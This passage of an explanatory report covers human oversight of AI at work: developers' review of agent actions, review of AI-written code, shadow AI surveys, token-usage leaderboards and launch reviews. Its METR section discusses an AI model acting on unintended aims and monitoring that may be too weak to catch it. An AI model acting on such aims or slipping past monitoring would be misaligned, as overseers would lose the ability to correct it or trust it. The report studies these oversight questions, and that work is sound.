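Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless, but the result gives little reason to expect warnings or training courses to help much. Developers who inspected diffs, which show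 exactly what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve several of the riskier actions without close review. That could be because a diff gives them something concrete to check, or because careful people are more likely to open one.

Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did. Many of the others would have trouble finding out afterwards which command they had approved too quickly.

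### Reviewing the code that agents write

Programmers can also catch mistakes after the agent has finished. In most companies, a code change begins as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the main program. When agents write the code, reviewers have many more of these proposals to read.

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year, and measured output in merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and found that pull requests per active developer had doubled by April 2026. Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

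| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Yet the share of changes that engineers later reverted, or undid, didn't rise. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews may never have caught much. The faults may also still be in the code, because engineers revert a change only when someone notices a problem, and fewer people were reading the code. He and colleagues regard the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reverts miss many defects, outages and changes that make code harder to maintain. Counts of outages and customer-reported faults would be a better test.

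Volume seems to have been the main problem at this company. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with an AI label were no less likely to get a human review than the others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), however, found that in public code from 224 organizations, pull requests with traceable AI use were typically less likely to get a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers were also writing less than half as many comments per line as in early 2024, whether or not the change showed signs of AI use.

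Individual reviewers may also become more lenient with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests in open-source projects. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects went down, so reviewers weren't getting more lenient about everything. But the study didn't measure whether the agents' code improved. If the code did improve, a good reviewer would also have approved more of it and found less to comment on.

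### Amazon's extra reviews

Some companies have responded to accidents by requiring a second person's review. In December 2025, an outage hit an Amazon service that helps cloud customers track their costs, and the Financial Times linked it to an AI coding tool. In a February 2026 statement, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It confirmed that it had since introduced "mandatory peer review for production access".

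In March, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, Fortune (2026) reported that a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, had written that more senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It said that only one of the outages involved such a tool, and that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. The senior sign-off is therefore unconfirmed, unlike the peer review, although Amazon disputes that AI caused the outage that led to that review.

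A second engineer could well have prevented the wiki mistake if she had known the page was out of date. She would be much less useful if she had forty changes to approve that afternoon and knew no more about them than the first engineer did. Amazon didn't say in its statement whether its peer reviewers have stopped anything. It could test them by occasionally planting a faulty request for production access and seeing whether the reviewer refuses it.

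## Company rules on AI tools and dashboards of AI use

A permission prompt controls what an AI agent does after a company has adopted it. Companies also decide which AI tools their staff may use, usually by keeping a list of approved products and reviewing anything new. Many are pressing staff to use more AI, and some have measured how much each person uses.

### Unapproved tools and the 71% figure

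On September 7, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a blog post about shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use outside their organization's approved systems and processes. For example, a support worker at the online retailer might paste a customer's complaint into a chatbot through her personal account. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the agency warned that the chatbot's provider may keep such information or use it to improve the service. The agency advised organizations to reduce unapproved use rather than try to eliminate it, since they can't block every AI tool.

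The NCSC put much of the blame for unapproved AI use on company rules. *Your policy is why they went around you* (Heaton, 2026) quotes the agency's prediction that where security policies "cannot meet business needs", staff will keep adopting new services before anyone has assessed them. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’*, the agency also thinks people turn to unapproved tools because existing policies are unclear or too strict. Its view is more credible than a software company's because it has no product to sell, but its best-known number came from a software company.

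Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% of UK employees have used AI tools their employer hadn't approved. The figure comes from a survey of 2,003 UK employees that Microsoft paid the polling company Censuswide to conduct in October 2025. Microsoft sells AI tools to employers, and its UK chief executive concluded that only "enterprise-grade AI" gives employees what they want.

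The 71% includes anyone who has ever used an unapproved consumer tool at work, even once to reword an email. Microsoft's figure for weekly use is 51%. Respondents most often used consumer AI assistants for workplace messages (49%) and for reports and presentations (40%), while 22% used them for financial tasks. Some of this use may have exposed confidential data, but the survey doesn't show how much. When Microsoft asked why people used these tools, 41% said they were used to them from their personal lives, and 28% said their company didn't provide an approved one.

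### What executives say about their own companies

In a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY, 47% of AI decision-makers said they knew their organization had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster, according to Gonzalez's *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (2026). EY (2026) released the survey in September, and Neely's *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (2026) describes it in more detail. Earlier in the year, similar gaps appeared in a poll of technology companies by EY (2026) and in a survey by the advisory firm Grant Thornton, as Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports.

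| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| EY, published September 2026 | 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion | 98% had a formal AI policy, and 26% couldn't detect unauthorized AI agents in their own systems |
| EY, January to February 2026 | 500 leaders at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees | 52% of department-level AI projects had no formal approval or oversight |
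| Grant Thornton, February to March 2026 | 950 senior business leaders | 75% of boards had approved major AI investments, and 48% had set no expectations for governing AI |

EY and Grant Thornton produced these surveys, and both sell advice to companies worried about the results. EY's 47% covers any company that bypassed its process "at some point", so a company that skipped one review counts the same as one that skips most of them. Neely gives the 47% as a share of the companies testing or using AI agents, which were 91% of the total. If that is right, about 43% of all the companies surveyed bypassed their process. With 202 respondents, the margin of error is about seven points either way.

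The 52% figure seems to rest on executives' own estimates, and executives can't easily count projects they haven't been told about. In the same poll, 85% of technology leaders prioritized speed to market over "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment", an alternative few companies would choose. The poll would have been more informative with a question about how many days of delay leaders would accept for a safety review.

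EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* reports that 96% of respondents to a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project. This doesn't show that the requirements were bad, since a review that never delayed anything would probably be a formality.

### Are senior leaders more willing to take risks?

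Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) reports that 69% of senior leaders put speed ahead of security when they use AI, compared with 37% of front-line employees, though companies often assume that it is staff who break the rules. The figures come from Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software.

It is hard to tell how Teramind got its findings. *Your Approved AI Tools Are the New Governance Blind Spot* (2026) says the company surveyed 300 top security executives, but that doesn't explain how it knows what front-line staff think. The full report, *The Shadow AI Behavior Report* (2026), combines Teramind's own data with other people's research and calls its findings "directional".

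TechIntelPro describes a survey of 2,000 employees at larger UK and US companies, which also found that 69% of top executives and 66% of directors and senior vice presidents put speed first. This appears to be a survey that the security company BlackFog published in January 2026, months before Teramind's report. Teramind may have taken its comparison from that survey, in which case the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

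The difference between leaders and staff is plausible, since leaders are more likely to get credit for a fast launch and may get exceptions to rules more easily. But people who say speed matters more than security may still follow the rules, and these surveys didn't measure what anyone did.

### When one manager sets the deadline and the control

Suppose the retailer's head of operations announces on September 1 that a new AI agent for handling returns must be running by October 1. She also requires the security team to review every new agent, and that team has a six-week backlog. The engineers can't obey both orders. She will certainly notice if they miss the launch, but she may never find out that they skipped the review unless the agent causes an accident.

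The engineers will probably skip it. She gets her launch on time without telling anyone to break the rule, and if something goes wrong she can point to the policy. This is decoupling again, though she may not have intended it, since she may never have compared the two dates.

More training wouldn't help, because the engineers already know the rule. She could move the launch to late October, pay for more reviewers, or approve an exception in her own name. An exception would leave the agent unreviewed, but there would at least be a record of who made the decision.

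In EY's poll of technology companies, 50% said that the people in charge of AI governance could stop an important project on their own authority if it failed the company's safety and ethics rules. Another 42% said this would take the board or the chief executive. In those companies, the people who must enforce the rules may also be the ones pressing for the launch. Tom Puthiyamadam of Grant Thornton told Axios that companies are under pressure "to move fast and show results from AI", and chief executives probably feel that pressure most.

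### Does an approved tool reduce unapproved use?

The usual advice is to give staff a good approved tool. Heaton argues that staff will use an unapproved tool if the approved one is slower, worse or "three approvals away". *Shadow AI Is Exposing the Same Failures Teams Have Ignored For Years* (Arko-Adjei, 2026) makes a similar case and adds that companies should treat summarizing internal meeting notes differently from uploading confidential client data. Both writers are consultants giving their opinions, but their advice fits what happened at the print shops, where staff kept recording their work once they could do it on paper.

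An approved tool would most clearly help the 28% in Microsoft's survey who said they didn't have one. It may do less for the 41% who preferred what they used at home. In the survey TechIntelPro describes, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if there was no approved option, which suggests some would stop doing so if they had one.

Employees may have an approved tool and still use it in an unapproved way. *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* (Milburn, 2026) reports BlackFog's finding that about 34% of respondents used free versions of tools their company had approved. Teramind says 67% of companies' AI activity runs through personal accounts on platforms the company has licensed. Akamai, which also sells security products, says nearly half of companies' AI use bypasses corporate security. These figures measure different things, so they can't be combined, but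 they suggest that buying licenses isn't enough. Some employees may not have a license, or may find it easier to stay logged in to their own account. Others may not want their employer to read what they ask.

There is little academic evidence on any of this. State of AI, a site that summarizes research, cites work from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research that drew on 17 leaders and found that comprehensive governance led to more unapproved AI use. This agrees with the NCSC's view, but the sample is very small. The cause could also run the other way, since companies that discover a lot of unapproved use are likely to write more rules.

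The retailer could run a better test by giving company accounts to half its support teams, chosen at random, and three months later asking everyone anonymously which tools they had used that week. If unapproved use fell only in the teams with accounts, the accounts would be the likely reason. The retailer would learn much less from its network traffic, because staff can use AI tools on their own phones.

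### Ranking staff by how much AI they use

While companies were restricting which AI tools staff could use, some were also tracking their staff's AI use. The usual measure is tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes. Munis (2026) reports that a Meta employee built a leaderboard of token use across the company's more than 85,000 employees. It listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". The employee built it independently, so management did not impose this measure on staff.

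Amazon staff ran the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of AI use, according to a Financial Times report that Fortune (2026) cited in May. Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce also used up tokens on purpose because they treated the usage figures as targets. People in the industry call this "tokenmaxxing".

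The count can rise without any more useful work being done. Suppose the retailer ranks two engineers, Nadia and Ben, who each fix ten bugs a week. Nadia starts telling her agent to summarize all of the company's code every morning, but never reads the summaries. Ben learns to give clearer instructions, so his agent needs fewer attempts. The table assumes that a million tokens cost $5.

| | Tokens a week before | Tokens a week after | Weekly cost after | Bugs fixed a week, before and after |
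|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 2 million | 8 million | $40 | 10 |
| Ben | 2 million | 1 million | $5 | 10 |
| Total | 4 million | 9 million | $45 | 20 |

The dashboard shows that AI use has more than doubled and that Nadia ranks first. But the two engineers fix no more bugs than before, and Ben, who has become better at using the agent, now ranks last. The log is accurate, since Nadia's agent did use eight million tokens. The token count was probably a fair guide to who was using AI until the ranking gave people a reason to inflate it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

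Token counts are especially easy to inflate. Nadia needs only a minute to set up the daily summary, and the retailer pays for the tokens. A measure closer to the work, such as the number of pull requests, would be harder to inflate, but an engineer could still split one change into two.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meta and Amazon had soon dropped the tracking. Amazon's Dave Treadwell reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." The press reports are good evidence that some people inflated their counts, but it is unclear how many did or how much of the total was waste.

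Companies counted AI use because they wanted staff to discover new ways to use the tools, and an employee who never opens a tool can't discover any. Managers can also use the counts to see who may need help getting started and to control costs, since tokens cost money whether or not the work is useful. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped use. The counts cause problems when companies also use them to judge employees.

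### Restricting and counting at the same time

A list of approved tools and a usage dashboard can together mislead managers about how employees use AI. Suppose a support worker at the retailer drafts her replies with a chatbot on her own phone because the approved tool is slow. The dashboard counts only the approved tool, so it shows that she doesn't use AI, and her manager tells her to use it more. She then has the approved tool summarize old emails for a few minutes a day but keeps drafting replies on her phone. Her manager now thinks she has switched to the approved tool, although she is still putting customers' details into the unapproved one.

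Her manager could find this out by asking her, but only if she can answer safely. The NCSC recommends a culture in which staff can talk openly about security and the tools they would like to use. Heaton suggests asking "what are you using, and what does it save you" and not punishing anyone for the answer. If the support worker says her own chatbot saves her an hour a day, the retailer learns where its customers' details are going and what is wrong with the approved tool. But if she gets a warning for saying so, her colleagues will tell the manager they use only the approved tool.

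## Launch reviews and audits inside companies that build or buy AI

Before the online retailer's refund agent deals with its first customer, someone has to decide whether it is ready. Many companies make this decision in a launch review, where reviewers approve or reject a whole product or AI model. A supervisor who wrongly approves one refund loses the retailer perhaps $300, but an agent wrongly approved at launch can repeat that mistake thousands of times. Refusing a launch is also harder than refusing a refund, because it holds up a whole team and often an executive who has promised a date.

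### A safety board shared by OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its products, such as the search engine Bing. In its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one would trigger a review before its first release. Microsoft said they had set up the process in 2021, before any law required it, and had used it for several models, including GPT-4.

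The statement left out a test that had bypassed the board. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used OpenAI's models, then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board hadn't reviewed the test. The New Yorker later investigated, drawing on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. It found that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft had gone ahead anyway, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

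In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told its technology chief, Mira Murati, that the legal department saw no need for the board to review GPT-4 Turbo. When she asked the company's top lawyer, he said he hadn't told Altman that. This is evidence of confusion or worse about who could grant an exemption, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI skipped the review.

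The board was supposed to clear a model before it reached the public, but Microsoft controlled Bing, and OpenAI's objection seems to have worked only as advice. Waiting would also have hurt Microsoft, which was preparing to challenge Google in search, while the users exposed to an untested model didn't know they were part of a test. No outsider had a right to see the board's decisions. The public learned of the test about a year and a half later, because a former employee talked to a newspaper.

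The board depended on each company to bring it the models. The board would have been much harder to bypass if Microsoft's engineers could not connect a new model to Bing until the board released it, though Microsoft might never have agreed to that.

### Meta lets product teams approve most launches

Whereas Microsoft bypassed a review that stayed in place, Meta changed its review process. For years, Meta's staff had to review new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks such as privacy violations and harm to minors, and approve them before they went out to billions of users. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, based on internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments.

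Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements to address them. The team itself verifies before launch that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, including some that involve new risks, but the product team usually decides whether to request a human review.

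The people a reviewer could once block therefore now make most of the decisions, and they are also the ones who suffer from delays. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He added that most engineers aren't privacy experts, and that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises".

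Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". The documents show it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Fortune (2025) notes that Meta neither confirmed nor denied the details.

A reasonable argument for the change is that reviewers who spend most of their time on harmless updates have little left for dangerous ones. If Meta reviewed 1,000 features a year and automated 900 of the reviews, the same staff could spend ten times as long on each of the other 100. But this works only if the dangerous features end up among those 100 and the company keeps its reviewers. Business Insider reported in October 2025 that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organization as automation replaced some of the manual work.

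Meta also said it audits the automated decisions on projects that people don't assess. This could be a good safeguard, depending on how many decisions it checks and what the auditors look at. If 18 of the 900 automated approvals were serious mistakes and Meta rechecked a random 5%, it could expect to find about one. It might miss even that one if the auditor read only the questionnaire, since a team that overlooked a risk wouldn't have mentioned it there. Meta would need to sample more heavily where mistakes would do the most harm, and have someone examine the feature itself.

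Regulators have some power over these reviews. Current and former Meta employees told Allyn and Bond that the company's 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission over its handling of personal data made privacy reviews compulsory. An internal announcement said that decisions about products and user data in the EU would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters, where stricter rules apply. But because the agreement is about personal data, it gives the commission less reason to look at how Meta reviews a feature for its effects on teenagers.

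### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Nobody outside saw the safety board's decisions, and regulators see only part of Meta's. Anthropic has let outsiders examine some of its internal claims about risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One part covers misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic rated that risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security implications. The post also points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its automated safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

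In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

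The reason for a low rating affects how long it stays valid. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, each more capable model Anthropic builds weakens the argument. If it is safe because monitoring would catch bad behavior, the argument can carry over to the next model, provided that the monitoring works. Jurkovic and colleagues also suspected that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, so someone who read only that version could not have reached the same conclusion.

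METR had already reached a similar split verdict in May, and did so again in November.

| METR's review | Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the risk | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated research | Very low risk | Agreed | The evidence in the report was inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | Low risk | Agreed, as a best guess | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
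| November 2026, automated research | Low risk | Agreed | The models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

The May review is the clearest case of an outsider catching a specific error. Anthropic had supported its claim with a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The error mattered because the survey was small, and few outside readers could have found it. METR also thought the sample was too small to reveal much about the overall risk, but it still agreed with the conclusion because newer evidence, including its own tests, supported it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

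None of these reviews was a condition for using or releasing a model. METR couldn't stop Anthropic from doing either, and its October review covered models from July, so it delayed nothing. This probably made the arrangement easier for Anthropic to accept. Anthropic could also veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR says its conclusions didn't change after Anthropic's feedback. An unused veto is still a problem, because readers never find out about the reviews that a company does suppress.

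Anthropic changed these terms in mid-October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. It argued that the public can't see all the evidence on safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers, so an independent evaluator should see it on the public's behalf. Evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers got company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic gave up its veto. Anthropic can still redact information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, but METR can tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

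Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison describes METR's access better than its authority, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings.

An outside assessor is also limited in what it can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was part of a high-access project, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern, particularly in an assessment of how fast AI research is speeding up. But METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on points where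 experts could disagree.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR could describe every redaction that was important to its conclusions. This is better than silent deletion because readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. They would learn more about how far to trust METR's conclusions if a second evaluator with the same access reached a judgment without seeing METR's.

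### The people who run the reviews

Unlike METR's researchers, who don't work for Anthropic, most people who review AI products are employees whose company can deny them a promotion. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners in 19 organizations about their efforts to make AI fairer and safer. Many of the practitioners did this work on top of their official jobs. Their companies often acted only after bad press or pressure from regulators, and the usual measures of success didn't count harm that a review had prevented. This is another case of work-benefit disparity, because the reviewer spends the time and annoys her colleagues, while the benefit goes to users who don't know what she prevented.

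Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, based on interviews with 25 people in such roles. Product launches took priority over ethics, and ethical concerns were hard to express in the metrics that companies reward. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the working relationships that reviewers relied on, so a reviewer who had persuaded a product manager to consult her early might be dealing with a different manager a few months later. The researchers described the companies' policies as decoupled from their practices. Staff who raised concerns took a considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalized groups.

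These interviews took place before most companies had put generative AI into their products, and new laws have since given some reviewers more to cite. More recent research suggests that commercial priorities still dominate. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 practitioners and interviewed ten about how they involve the people their systems affect. Official guidance recommends involving these people partly to anticipate harm and share power, but the practitioners mostly did it to serve customers better or to comply with rules. Half of the technology leaders in EY's poll said their governance staff could stop an important project, but reviewers who have never dared to stop one might answer differently.

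The interviews can't show how often a review prevents harm. People who choose review work probably believe in it, and they may overestimate how dangerous a blocked product would have been. A product manager might say, sometimes correctly, that the reviewer had misunderstood the product. Companies could provide better evidence by recording how many launches their reviews changed, delayed or stopped, and by tracking what happened to products that launched despite an objection.

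### New York City's audits of hiring tools

A company that buys AI may also need an audit of the whole product before using it. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, the first law in the world to require public bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses such a tool.

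The audit compares how often the tool gives a favorable result to people of different sexes and races. Suppose the retailer screens applicants for its New York warehouse with software that passes 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. In US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign, though it doesn't prove discrimination. Local Law 144 relies on publicity to get employers to stop using tools with low ratios, and doesn't require them to stop.

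Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision. Under the city's narrow interpretation, the tool's score must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a conclusion that people reached in other ways. If the retailer's hiring manager gives the score the same weight as the interview, the retailer can conclude that it needs no audit, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

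For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. Some of the other 373 may not have used an automated hiring tool, some may have decided that theirs fell outside the rules, and some may have ignored the law. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a problem the researchers call null compliance. Without access to the employers' hiring systems, they couldn't calculate a rate of violations.

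Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them or stopped using the tool. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected every public audit they could find across the city as of early November 2024, which came to only 44 reports covering 116 audits. They note that some auditors who had done this work said the audits were not full evaluations of a hiring tool. For instance, a tool could treat men and women equally and still be useless at picking good employees.

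New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025, the State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the department handled complaints and reviewed companies' compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 among the same companies.

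If all 17 were real violations, the department caught about 6% of them. But they were only potential violations, and the state auditors faced much the same difficulty as the students. According to a summary in the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or hadn't posted an audit, and those are the employers an enforcement agency most needs to find. Waiting for complaints won't help much, since applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

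Even with better enforcement, employers would have a reason not to post an audit. If the retailer posts one with a ratio of 0.75, it gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. If it posts nothing, it risks a fine of up to $1,500 per violation, and only if the department can show that the law covers its software. The city could weaken this incentive by requiring every large employer to file a short statement each year that either links to its audit or explains why it doesn't need one. The retailer would then have to write that its managers give the score no more weight than the interview, and an inspector could ask those managers whether that was true.

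## Confidential incident reporting in aviation

American pilots can protect themselves by reporting their own mistakes, and people send more than 100,000 such reports a year to a voluntary system. The system is a useful comparison because we can't learn what an oversight tool needs to succeed from failed tools alone. It also differs from New York's audits, where an employer can be hurt by posting an honest one.

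The system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on December 1, 1974. While approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early, and hit a mountaintop. Everyone on board died. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

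The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and can suspend pilots' licenses for violations, started a voluntary reporting program in 1975. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA as recognizing that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the program. The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA could not punish pilots and, as *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains, wanted the reports for its own research on human performance. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

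### What happens to a report

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes an incident he reported. While he was flying over California, another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction to "remain clear" of the airspace around a busy airport. He thought he was "cleared" to enter it and briefly flew through a corner. Nothing happened, but the same misunderstanding could be fatal on another day.

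Anyone can file a report, online or on a postage-free form. Of the 8,846 reports sent in February 2026, 4,695 came from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,418 from private and other general aviation pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 266 from air traffic controllers. The rest came from mechanics, dispatchers, the military and others.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the next steps. Two analysts read each report within five working days. The analysts are pilots, controllers and mechanics, many of them retired, and they may phone the reporter if something is unclear. A strip at the top of the form has the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. The analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved, and NASA later destroys the original report.

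The pilot needs that receipt only if the FAA learns of his mistake in some other way, for instance from a controller. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises not to fine him or suspend his license if he meets four conditions:

- he broke the rule by accident and not deliberately
- the incident didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that he was unfit to fly
- the FAA hasn't found him in violation of its rules in the previous five years
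- he can prove that he sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he knew or should have known about it

The FAA can still put the violation on his record. It doesn't ask NASA for reports and can't use them against anyone, except for reports about crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names still attached. The FAA says NASA has never had a breach of confidentiality.

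When a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever is responsible, but it can't order them to make changes. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. Another alert led FAA staff to discover that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart gave different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting.

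Everyone else can learn from the reports through a public database and a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, which NASA says typically gets over 1.5 million reads a year.

### Why people file

The system received about 400 reports a month at first. It received 106,087 in 2023, and by April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million in total. NASA says it now generally gets more than 10,000 a month, though February's count was lower. These figures somewhat overstate how many people choose to write to NASA, because airlines and other organizations can forward copies from their own reporting systems.

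AOPA says pilots often file for the protection of the waiver, and the law firm Shackelford notes that some see the report as a "get out of jail free" card. Suppose a pilot thinks the FAA has a 5% chance of noticing his mistake and suspending his license for 30 days. By filing, he avoids an expected loss of a day and a half of flying. He also takes very little risk, because the FAA won't see the report. But if the FAA had no other way of finding out, he would gain nothing from the waiver.

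The promise is easier to believe because NASA holds the reports instead of the FAA. If the FAA held them, a future administrator could change the policy and go through the files. Once NASA has destroyed the names, it can't hand them over.

General Aviation News (2025) gives an official estimate that filing a report takes about 30 minutes, for a total of 50,000 hours a year. It attributes this time to employees, but US agencies normally use such "burden hours" to measure the time spent by the people who fill in a form. Half an hour is much longer than the printers needed to log a job, but a pilot may go months without an incident worth reporting.

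Pilots can see that the system leads to changes, though their own reports seldom prompt one. In February 2026 NASA issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports it received. NASA also says the reports contributed to larger changes, such as the 1981 rule that bars crews from unnecessary conversation at critical stages of a flight.

The effect of each feature is hard to separate because people get all of them together. The waiver is unlikely to be the only reason people file, since flight attendants file about one report in seven even though they probably have less to fear from the FAA than pilots do. A good test would be whether pilots who can't get the waiver, because of a violation in the past five years, file less often than other pilots. Nobody can run that test on NASA's records, because NASA removes the names.

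### Warnings before the 2025 Washington collision

People may file reports for years without anyone fixing the problem. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an airliner landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that there had been plenty of warnings.

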